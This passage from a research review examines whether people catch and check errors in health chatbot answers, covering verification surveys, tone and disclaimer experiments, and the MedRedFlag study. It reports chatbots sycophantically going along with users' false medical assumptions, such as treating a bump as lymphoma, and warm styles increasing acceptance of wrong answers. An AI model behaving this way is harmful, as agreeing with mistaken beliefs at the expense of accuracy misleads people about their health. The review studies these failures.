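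The experiment also included a question about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, with advice that leaned conservative, leaned liberal or was neutral. Republican and Democratic voters did not rate these versions differently, which suggests that they weren't judging the advice by whether it suited their politics. Participants as a whole found the conservative version less credible than the neutral one (3.06 against 3.42). However, the slant was mild, and the typical participant saw no political bias in any version. Reactions like that of the PRISM user who dismissed the vaccine answers may appear only on more divisive subjects.

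Landrum and colleagues measured scepticism about medicine with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Participants who agreed more strongly considered the AI nurse more competent (a correlation of 0.18). Scepticism was not significantly correlated with how competent participants considered ChatGPT (−0.04) or the human nurse (−0.08), although more sceptical participants found the human nurse slightly less trustworthy (−0.13).

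The researchers suggest that an AI nurse appeals to sceptics because it seems to offer medical expertise from outside the medical establishment. If so, people who trust their own judgment over a doctor's may be less guarded with a chatbot that presents itself as a health specialist. The correlation is small (0.18, or about 3% of the variation in ratings) and comes from an exploratory analysis. Participants rated the source's competence, not whether a particular answer was right.

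### Errors that come in with the question

If a user's question rests on a false assumption and the chatbot answers it as asked, the answer agrees with what the user already believes, so the user has no conflict to notice. Language models are prone to this because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected questions of this kind from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions from the public. They used GPT-5 to search 33,090 questions and answers for cases where the clinician had corrected an assumption and, in effect, answered a different question. They found 1,103, about one in thirty. A physician reviewed 300 of these and found only seven that did not belong.

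In an example the researchers wrote to resemble real posts, a frightened person finds a small bump under an armpit and asks for the best lymphoma treatments. A clinician would explain that lymphoma is rare and that the bump is probably minor. A chatbot may skip that explanation and describe chemotherapy and radiation.

The researchers put 100 of the real questions to five models. They scored whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it still gave what the user had asked for as though the assumption were sound:

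| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

The two figures add up to 161%, so at least 61% of GPT-5's answers must have done both. Physicians reviewed ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction and found that in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less, while the rest of the text supplied the information the user wanted. Someone who already believes they have lymphoma could easily read past one sentence of doubt to reach a page about treatment.

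Better information only partly solved the problem. When Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, nearly every answer corrected one, but GPT-5 still went along with them 60% of the time and Claude 33%. Adding retrieved medical passages lowered GPT-5's correction rate from 88% to 75%, though it also went along with the assumptions slightly less often (67%). The models seem to treat answering the question as part of being helpful, even right after correcting the mistake it rests on.

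These rates apply to questions that a clinician had already found faulty, so they don't describe everyday use. The scoring was also strict. If a person with diabetes asked how to remove a splinter from a red toe, any answer that explained how counted as going along with the assumption, even if it also urged the person to see a doctor. GPT-5 scored the answers, including its own, but it agreed with physicians 93% of the time, and using Claude as the judge made no major difference. No users took part, so it is unknown how many would have noticed the corrections.

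A user who asks directly whether a belief is true may do better. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 149 US students used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, depending on their subscription) to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change, including common myths. Their average score for misconceptions about flu vaccination fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a 7-point scale, and their attitude to the vaccine improved from 5.84 to 6.18. Their score for misconceptions about climate change stayed at 2.20, perhaps because they had few to begin with.

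Every conversation about the vaccine included explanations that countered misconceptions, and 44% mentioned agreement among experts. The main difference from MedRedFlag is probably the task. A student who asks ChatGPT to assess a claim about the flu vaccine is asking whether the claim is true, whereas a person who asks how to treat lymphoma already assumes the diagnosis is correct.

The study had no control group that answered the questionnaire twice without using ChatGPT, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the subject or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Lu and colleagues measured beliefs straight after the conversations and do not report whether the change lasted. The students were fairly well informed at the start, so the result may not carry over to people with firm objections to vaccines. If a chatbot can persuade people to give up a false belief, it can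 presumably also mislead them when its answer is wrong.

### Whether a little knowledge is worse than none

Many people think that knowing a little medicine is worse than knowing none, because it makes people trust their own judgment too much. With chatbots, a little knowledge could plausibly do harm by narrowing the questions people ask. A person with no idea what is wrong describes the symptoms, but one who has read about lymphoma asks about lymphoma and gets an answer about lymphoma. In the Oxford trial, narrow questions also led the models to answer narrowly. In one well-known case, a man who had studied nutrition at college poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT about replacing table salt, but a single case can't show that he would have been safer if he had known less.

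No study appears to have tested whether people with a little medical knowledge catch fewer errors in a chatbot's health answers than people with none. A proper test would measure people's medical knowledge and show them both right and wrong answers. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero acknowledge not measuring medical knowledge, and Landrum and colleagues measured attitudes to medicine.

The nearest work is *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, which studies whether brief exposure to medical information makes people more confident than their diagnoses justify. It measures overconfidence as average confidence minus average accuracy, so someone who is 80% confident but right 60% of the time scores 20 points. Participants make the diagnoses themselves, so the study doesn't show how overconfidence affects the way people check a chatbot's answers. People who are overconfident in their own diagnosis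 might miss a chatbot's errors, or they might argue with it.

The Dunning–Kruger effect, which people often cite to support the idea, is the different claim that those with the least knowledge or skill overestimate their competence the most. In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, a national US survey linked to web-browsing data, the worst-performing quarter of participants did overrate their ability to tell true health information from false. Overconfident people also visited more low-credibility health websites and were worse at recognising real cancer risk factors. Further analysis suggested, however, that poor discernment explained these links and that overconfidence was a symptom of it.

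Overconfidence and low ability are hard to separate because overconfidence is measured as the gap between people's self-estimates and their actual scores. Suppose everyone guesses that they do better than 60% of other people. The bottom quarter actually does better than about 12% on average, so it overrates itself by about 48 points, while the top quarter underrates itself by about 28. Since everyone makes the same guess, the differences in overconfidence reflect only differences in score. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* examines the effect as an explanation for attitudes to vaccines and, as its title states, concludes that it does not explain them.

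Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews research on AI use and learning and argues that language models can improve what people produce while making them worse at judging their own performance. On this account, skilled and unskilled users end up more alike in confidence than in understanding. If this holds for health, a user's confidence would be an even weaker sign of whether they had caught an error. However, Koch did not test the argument on health questions.

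*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research finding that experts tend to discount good advice from AI, while novices tend to follow poor advice. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. A lay person with long experience of an illness might likewise ignore a chatbot's correct statement that the guidance has changed.

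### Health literacy

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and judge health information. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (2026), a review, lists it as a protective factor because it helps people evaluate claims accurately. There is little direct evidence that it helps them catch a chatbot's errors.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot answers about five health problems. Five of the answers were inaccurate. On average, 58% of participants disagreed that these were accurate, 23% agreed and the rest were neutral. Participants rejected accurate answers 14% of the time. They caught the errors about heartburn (77%) and a child's fever (71%) most often, and those about chest pain and headache with disturbed vision least often (42% each).

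Participants may have caught more errors about heartburn and fever because of practice rather than familiarity with these ailments, since everyone saw the answers in the same order, with the ones about heartburn and fever last. Each inaccurate answer also seems to have come right after an accurate one on the same problem, which gave participants some of the knowledge they needed to spot the error. This may be why they did much better than the participants of Shekar and colleagues, who rejected only 13% of low-accuracy answers. The researchers decided which answers were inaccurate without a clinician's review.

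Denecke and Gabarron found no significant association between health literacy and trust in the chatbot's advice. Health literacy may still help people catch errors. A highly literate reader should trust accurate answers more and inaccurate ones less, and the two effects could cancel out in an analysis that combines all the answers. They also measured health literacy with a single question about how confident people felt in understanding health information, and a confident person may still misread it. Of the 115 participants, 109 were at least somewhat confident, so the study had very few people with low health literacy by its own measure.

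Training can improve some of the relevant skills. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a randomised trial in which Ringle and Jensen-Doss gave some of 250 US parents a short podcast that taught critical health literacy through stories. Those parents scored higher than the control group on critical thinking about health claims and preferred treatments with better evidence. Alsaad and Aldossary showed 483 WhatsApp users an educational video, after which they were better at identifying health misinformation. The video taught viewers to check links, examine pictures and look for the label that marks a message as forwarded, but an error in a chatbot's answer often comes with none of these clues.

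## How often users check, and which users do

Users can check a chatbot's answer even when they notice nothing wrong with it. In surveys, the share who say they check ranges from a fifth to nine in ten. Very few studies have recorded what users actually do.

### What users report

In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 adults from several countries through Prolific in May 2024. They asked participants which online sources they had used for health in the past year, and whether they had cross-checked and whether they had followed the information from each. Of the 63 people who had used chatbots, 12 (19%) had cross-checked the answers and 30 (48%) had followed the advice.

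Participants cross-checked information from search engines much more often (49.5%) than information from chatbots, although they trusted both sources about equally. A search already shows the user several pages, so comparing them takes little extra effort. Chatbot users who described how they checked mostly mentioned Google searches and reputable health websites. None mentioned consulting a health professional, which was the most common method among people checking search results.

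The highest figure comes from Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026). Merck Manuals, a medical reference work published by the drug company Merck, commissioned the Harris Poll to survey 2,057 US adults in February and March 2026. Of the 1,285 who had used AI tools for medical information, 90% said they took steps to check it. The most common steps were talking to a health professional (41%), comparing the answer with other AI tools or websites (39%), checking the sources in the answer (37%) and searching academic or medical databases (32%). TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources* calls the respondents patients, but Harris surveyed adults in general.

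Other surveys fall in between. Rock Health, which invests in digital health companies, surveyed 8,000 US adults in December 2025 and reported the results in *The tortoise and the hare of care*. According to EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*, 81% of the chatbot users in that survey took some action after getting an answer. Of those who took action, 42% searched further to verify the answer, or about 34% of all the chatbot users. In KFF's poll of February and March 2026, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional.

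| Survey | Date | What it counted | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and Bickmore | May 2024 | Cross-checked a chatbot's information in the past year | 19% |
| Rock Health | December 2025 | Searched further to verify an answer | about 34% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Later followed up with a doctor about physical health | 58% |
| Merck Manuals | February–March 2026 | Take any steps to check | 90% |

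### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. The Merck figure includes anyone who takes steps to check, so a person who has checked one answer in fifty can say yes. If every user has a one-in-five chance of checking each answer, 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) will have checked at least once after ten questions. A low rate of checking per answer can therefore produce a high share of people who ever check. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Yun and Bickmore also asked about a whole year.

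Surveys find lower figures when they ask how often people check. In May 2026, KFF asked people who got health information from social media how often they checked it. At least most of the time, 36% followed up with a doctor, 35% consulted another online source, and 21% looked at health agencies' websites. KFF's question was about social media, not chatbots, but regular checking is probably also much less common among chatbot users than the Merck figure suggests.

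The surveys also differ in what they count as a check. The KFF and Harris surveys were running in the same week, but 58% of KFF's respondents had followed up with a doctor, while only 41% of Harris's said they talked to a professional to confirm or clarify an answer. Many people see a doctor because they need treatment or because the chatbot advised it, rather than to check the answer. Surveys may also miss some checks. Almost all of Yun and Bickmore's participants also used search engines, and some may have read about the same problem elsewhere without thinking of it as cross-checking.

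Yun and Bickmore's sample is small. Twelve of the 63 participants checked, so the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 30%. The participants were also early users, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature, which gives users links to open, later that year.

Merck Manuals has an interest in the subject, since its announcement promotes its own reference work as a place to check AI answers. The 90% could still be accurate, but the announcement only summarises the question, and the exact wording matters a great deal here. Respondents in any of these surveys may also overstate a habit that sounds responsible.

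### An experiment that recorded the pages people opened

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) logged what 199 participants did as they each answered six multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, not health. The participants, recruited through Prolific, had an average age of 46. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers chose questions that chatbots often get wrong because sources conflict or because a detail in the wording is easy to miss.

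Participants saw a GPT-4.1 chatbot's answer next to each question and had to wait ten seconds before moving on. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, in a random arrangement that participants did not know about. On the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

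Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened Google's results for the question, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened during the task. The researchers sorted these into AI pages, such as other chatbots and AI summaries, and all other websites.

On each question, between 62% and 64% of participants opened at least one outside page, and they were mostly the same people each time. Eighty-two participants (41%) opened a non-AI website on all six questions, 63 (32%) never did, and 54 did so on some questions but not others. If everyone had been equally likely to open one, at the average rate of about 55% per question, only 3% would have done so every time (0.55⁶) and 1% never (0.45⁶).

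This split makes it less likely that the surveys differ because some count anyone who has ever checked. Over six questions, 72% of participants opened an outside page at least once, only about ten percentage points more than did so on a single question. When the same people check every time, asking more questions adds few new checkers. The difference could be larger over a year of health questions, since some would be more worrying than others.

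Participants' accounts of their checking did not match the logs well. The researchers asked them afterwards how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the answers, and classed 115 as checking under certain conditions, 33 as always checking and 51 as not mentioning it. The logs show fewer selective checkers and more constant ones. Part of the mismatch may arise because the question did not ask how often people checked, but people also seem to describe their checking as a response to the answer when it is closer to a habit.

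Checking only some answers would be a good safeguard if people picked the right ones. In this experiment, participants were no more likely to open another website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Many said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but evidently too few wrong answers sounded wrong to affect the overall rate of checking. The formula in the first section treats noticing and checking as separate steps, and here noticing seems to have led to little checking.

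### Whether the checks helped

The chatbot's answer strongly influenced the participants' answers, even though most of them looked elsewhere. With other factors held constant, their odds of answering correctly were almost eight times higher when the chatbot was right. Opening more non-AI websites made no significant difference to accuracy, either overall or when the chatbot was wrong.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants started from the chatbot's answer and treated one agreeing source as enough confirmation. The question design probably contributed, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. A quick search can also seem to confirm some health myths, but a search about a common illness usually leads to official guidance.

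Participants who tended to open more AI pages were more accurate, but opening more than usual on a particular question did not improve a participant's accuracy on it. People who consult several AI tools may therefore be more accurate for other reasons. When the chatbot was wrong, opening AI pages made no significant difference to accuracy.

The warm style did not change how often people checked, but it may have affected what they accepted. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy.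 Only seven participants mentioned the tone, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

Participants probably checked more often in this experiment than people do at home. They had a search button under every question, earned a small bonus for accuracy and knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension. The researchers also removed participants who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, who were probably among the least likely to check. But people may check an answer about their own health more carefully than one about elephants, and some participants may have searched in another browser window, where the extension could not record them.

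Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did use medical questions, in which Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people with access to AI checked other sources significantly less than people without it and answered less accurately. The study relied on participants' own reports of whether they had checked.

### Logs of real conversations

Chatbot logs show people asking about their own problems. But the logs contain only what users type, so they don't show whether a user opened a health website in another tab. No study of logs appears to have counted how often users check health answers.

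The closest figures to a rate of checking are for follow-up questions. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed conversations between patients and a chatbot from 956 visits and found that 81.5% consisted of a single message and a single reply. In at least those conversations, the patient did not ask the chatbot to explain, justify or correct its answer. Some of these patients may have accepted the answer, and others may have taken it to a clinician.

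*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined about 11,000 real health conversations. Users often asked for the same information repeatedly, especially about ambiguous problems such as mental health. Repeating a question can expose an inconsistency, but it does not count as checking here because the second answer comes from the same conversation.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* looked for signs of scrutiny in conversations with Claude on all subjects. When Claude had produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. The Decoder reports that the sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, and takes the result to mean that a polished appearance discourages checking. That is plausible for a neatly formatted diet plan, but people can also test a finished program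 by running it, which the logs would miss.

### Which users check

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, trust in chatbots predicted checking more strongly than any other factor they measured. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The researchers measured trust after the task, so checking may itself have lowered some participants' trust.

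Yun and Bickmore found weak evidence of the same pattern. People with a more positive attitude to AI reported slightly less cross-checking (a correlation of −0.13). Yun and Bickmore describe the correlation as positive in their discussion, but their table shows a negative one. Their measure of cross-checking also covered all online sources, not just chatbots.

Alhur and Alnasser (2026) studied people's intention to check AI health advice in *Modeling Behavioral Determinants of Following and Verifying AI-Generated Health Advice*. Between March and June 2025, they surveyed 487 adults in Saudi Arabia who had used AI for health, recruiting them through social media, WhatsApp groups and mailing lists. About three quarters had a university degree and 68% were men. The survey measured digital health literacy (how well people think they can find, judge and use health information online), confidence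 with technology, and how much mental effort the AI's answers required.

The researchers then estimated how each factor related to two intentions, with the others held constant. The figures are in standard deviations, so 0.36 means that people one standard deviation higher in literacy scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on the intention to check:

| Factor | Intention to check | Intention to follow without checking |
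|---|---|---|
| Digital health literacy | +0.36 | −0.18 |
| Confidence with technology | +0.25 | −0.16 |
| Mental effort | −0.27 | +0.29 |

People who found the answers hard work intended to check less, though this link was weaker among those confident with technology. Alhur and Alnasser argue that tired readers judge answers by signs such as fluent language. If so, long, dense answers may be harder to judge and less likely to be checked. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the effort caused the lower intention to check.

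People who say they intend to check may also not do so. In the same survey, 86.5% agreed that they would compare the AI's advice with another reliable source before acting, but 43.8% agreed that they would rely on it without consulting other sources if it sounded correct. These figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of respondents agreed with both statements. They may have had different situations in mind, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable. The confidence scale also included a question about whether people could compare AI information with other sources, so a link between confidence and the intention to compare is less surprising.

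The link between literacy and checking seems to shrink as the measure gets closer to behaviour. Alhur and Alnasser found a correlation of 0.56 between digital health literacy and the intention to check. Yun and Bickmore used the same literacy scale and found a correlation of only 0.12 with reported cross-checking. Yazan and colleagues measured only familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt", which did not significantly predict whether people opened other pages. It did predict better accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, so knowing about chatbots may help people judge what they find more than it prompts them to check.

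Many users say they check when more is at stake. Alon and Levkovich conclude from their review that people check occasionally, turning to clinicians or trusted websites when an error would matter more or when they doubt the answer. Only six of the 27 studies they reviewed examined checking, and none of those six concerned cancer or chronic disease. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people with a chronic illness consulted more types of sources but were no more likely to report cross-checking, although they presumably had more at stake.

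People have an obvious reason to check an answer that surprises them, but not one that fits their expectations. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Elsweiler and colleagues in which people failed to fact-check results that confirmed what they already believed. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were no more likely to check, and they agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often. Most participants rated their familiarity very low, so this result may reflect a vague sense of knowing something rather than prior knowledge.

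Age may matter too. KFF found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to have asked AI about their health without then consulting a doctor. Some of that difference must come from younger people using AI more and needing a doctor less.

### The cost of doubting correct answers

Trusting chatbots too little can also do harm. A person who ignores correct advice to seek urgent care for chest pain may be worse off than one who believes a false claim about vitamins. Yun and Bickmore found that fewer people followed advice from chatbots (48%) than from search engines (63%), and describe chatbot users as more cautious. They did not assess the quality of the advice, so some of that caution may have been misplaced.

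Yazan and colleagues knew which answers were right, so they could measure the downside of doubting the chatbot. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. A rating one standard deviation higher, about two points on a 7-point scale, was associated with 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but almost 80% lower odds of accepting the correct answer when it was right. Across all questions, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did slightly worse.

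This happened even though the chatbot was wrong half the time, which is when doubt should help most. With fewer wrong answers, the same doubt would do more harm. Trust in chatbots had the opposite pattern, with better results when the chatbot was right and worse results when it was wrong, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

Yazan and colleagues also count it as underreliance when people look up every answer and assume that web results are better. Looking up an answer is not the same as rejecting it, and a person who confirms a correct answer loses only time, but that time adds up. If one answer in ten is wrong, someone who checks everything makes nine confirming checks for each one that could find an error. Joko and colleagues found claims worth checking in 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations, so few people could check them all. In the one experiment that logged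 which answers users checked, they checked right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

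## What tone, warnings and checking buttons change

Chatbot companies decide what tone their products use, what notices appear beside answers and how easy it is to check an answer. These choices may affect how much misinformation users accept, because most users can't identify wrong answers by reading them. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but usually by asking people how much they trust an answer rather than by recording what they do next.

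### A friendly assistant with false answers

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested tone and checking together in a preregistered experiment with 477 US adults. Participants thought they were trying out a new health assistant based on ChatGPT. Each sent it one question from a list of samples and got a scripted reply that included false health claims. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

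Some participants used a conversational version of the assistant, named Aida, and others used a plain one. The conversational version remembered details from earlier in the chat, added greetings and small talk, and showed its replies letter by letter as if typing, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study. The false claims stayed on the screen only about eight seconds, so participants had little time to think them over.

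Each participant also had one of four options for checking the claims:

| Condition | What the participant could do |
|---|---|
| No option | Only read the answer |
| Cue only | See a sign about checking, but not act on it |
| Required check | Had to click a button and check before going on |
| Optional check | Click the button or skip it |

People found the false claims more credible when they came from the conversational version. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The conversational style weakened this assumption, which was associated with greater trust in the answers. According to Век, the style did not make participants think Aida was more accurate or objective, so it seems only to have removed a reason for distrust.

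The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the style raised trust. The researchers controlled the style but not participants' assumptions about machines, which they measured after the conversation, along with trust. Participants who already trusted Aida may have described it as less mechanical for that reason. The conversational version also combined small talk, memory and a typing effect, so the results don't show which mattered most.

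Participants who checked the information rated it as less credible, and Век reports that they also trusted the assistant less overall. The cue alone made almost no difference. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a "check this information" button that did not work. Only the warning would give people a reason for doubt, so it is hard to say which kind of cue failed.

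Век reports that 61 of the 122 participants clicked the button when checking was optional, while McVerry reports nearly half. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 59%. People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so the optional group alone could not show that checking lowers trust. The required check helps because it included people who would otherwise have skipped it.

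The check was probably also better than most checks people do at home. Participants used a verification website that was part of the experiment, whereas Yazan and colleagues found that opening ordinary websites made no significant difference to accuracy. The share of checks that find the error, d in the first section's formula, was therefore probably high in this experiment.

Every claim that participants could check was false, so the study does not show whether checking also weakens trust in true answers. A good check should raise or preserve trust in a true answer, but being asked to check might make people suspicious of correct advice too. To find out, researchers would have to give people both true and false claims and see whether checking widened the gap in trust between them.

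### Empathy and the typing effect

A chatbot can also seem human by expressing sympathy. *Does empathetic artificial intelligence influence users' intention to accept health misinformation?* (2026), in the *Journal of Information Science*, raises the concern that empathetic chatbots may help spread health misinformation while making consultations more pleasant. The clearest evidence on warmth in general comes from Yazan and colleagues, whose warm chatbot made people more likely to accept its wrong answers but did not change how often they checked.

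Empathy can also make accurate information more persuasive. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, describe earlier research on chatbots that corrected health misinformation, in which interactive chatbots were associated with fewer false beliefs and empathetic ones increased people's intention to get vaccinated. If empathy makes people more receptive to whatever a chatbot says, its effect on health depends on how often the chatbot is right.

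The typing effect seems to work in a similar way. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 1,059 German adults accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half saw it appear gradually as a chat, with typing indicators, and half saw it all at once under headings. Participants rated the chat as more objective, its source as more trustworthy and its information as more credible. The researchers had expected the chat to seem less objective because it was more like talking to a person.

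This held whether participants thought the replies came from a chatbot or a scientist, although they trusted the scientist more (5.64 against 5.11 on a 7-point scale). Greussing and colleagues suggest that a quick reply seems honest because it leaves less time to make something up, but a language model replies just as quickly when it is wrong.

The two experiments suggest different reasons why a chat-like style raises trust, since Liao and Sundar's participants reportedly did not see the conversational assistant as more objective. This may be because Greussing and colleagues changed only how the text appeared, while Liao and Sundar also changed what the assistant said. In both experiments, however, a change in presentation made people trust the same information more, although that information was true in one experiment and false in the other.

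### Notices that readers overlook

Many chatbots display a standing disclaimer. In January 2026, ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." In October 2023, Greussing and colleagues tested a similar warning with 508 German adults. Participants imagined a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Some first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might have quality problems.

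The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot (p = 0.11) or how credible they found the information (p = 0.15). It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. After allowing for other factors, participants' existing attitudes to chatbots accounted for about 23% of the variation in trust, and the disclaimer for about 0.5%.

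Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on it. Excluding those who failed did not change the result, but it left about 230 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. Greussing and colleagues also suggest that the disclaimer was too general and that the information may have matched what people already believed. The information was correct, so trusting it less would have been underreliance. The experiment therefore shows that a general disclaimer has little effect on trust in a correct answer, but leaves open whether one would help with a wrong answer.

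König and colleagues found that a label naming the source is just as easy to miss. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 774 German adults read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, and a nutritional scientist had checked them for accuracy. Half of the versions carried a note saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written the text, and the other half gave no source.

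About 42% of the people whose text had the note remembered that it mentioned a source. Of these, 85% correctly named ChatGPT or AI, or about 36% of everyone whose text had the note. The note did not significantly affect ratings of trust, interest or understanding, or people's willingness to act on the information or share it. Participants with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the source, so the note may reach the people who need it least.

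The researchers also asked participants to write a WhatsApp message to a friend summarising the text, and only 17 of the 569 who did so mentioned AI. A friend who received one of the other messages would not know that a chatbot had written the original, and would have one less reason to check it.

Neither experiment involved people asking about their own health, and members of online survey panels may skim more than worried patients do. But chatbot users see the same disclaimer under every answer, which probably makes it easier to ignore. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three further experiments, in which the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived scientific texts written by AI.

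### When the chatbot expresses doubt

A disclaimer that appears under every answer does little to help even a careful reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot would be more useful if it expressed doubt more often when it was wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the chatbot hedges on 60 of the wrong answers and 180 of the right ones. A hedged answer would then have a 25% chance of being wrong (60 out of 240), and an unhedged one about 5% (40 out of 760). If every answer carried the same disclaimer instead, the chance would be 10% for all of them.

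These numbers are invented. The benefit depends on how well the chatbot's expressed uncertainty matches its errors. The chatbots in Tiller's audit gave few caveats, although half of their answers were problematic.

In the best-known experiment on hedging in medical answers, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

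A company that changed a few words might therefore lose most of the benefit. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a current chatbot.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest later test of related ideas. Each of 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly saw one example of a chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the chatbot's answer was correct or incorrect. Some participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence advising them to double-check. Others saw icons for the sources, or nothing extra.

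The signs had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. The initial effect is more relevant, because users at home have to decide without being told the right answer. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever sign they saw, so the signs may have made less difference there, where users most want them. Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of the answers and the chatbot, but didn't test whether anyone would follow the advice or check it.

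Confidence signs can also mislead people into thinking that an answer has already been checked. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, who interpreted confidence scores differently. Some took a score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. For a user like her, a mistaken high score would be worse than no score.

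People nevertheless want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In the researchers' survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% considered this important for health and medical advice, more than for any other subject listed. Yet asking about the chatbot's confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

Stronger signs of doubt may also lead people to doubt correct answers. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. Telling users to be more sceptical has the same problem, and highlighting improves on that advice only if it marks wrong passages much more often than right ones.

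### What a required check adds and what it costs

A notice prevents an error only if the user sees it, remembers it, decides that it applies to this answer and makes the effort to check. Most readers in König's experiment either did not see the notice or did not remember it. When a check is required, the user does not have to decide to do it, and also gets something new to judge the claim by.

The new information probably matters more than the click. Liao and Sundar did not test a required click that gave no new information, such as an "I understand" button, but people who pressed it would know no more about the claim than people who had read a warning. If the verification website, rather than the click, changed people's minds, requiring them to click through to a poor source would do little good. An automatic check by a similar language model might also repeat the original mistake.

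Required checks take up users' time. In the first section's illustrative example, 20% of users notice an error, half of the rest check, and 60% of checks succeed. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong and that users also check half of the correct answers. Over 1,000 answers, optional checking would catch 24 errors that users had not noticed, and required checking would catch 48. Catching the extra 24 would take about 490 more checks, or roughly twenty per error. At a minute per check, users would spend about twenty minutes for each additional error caught.

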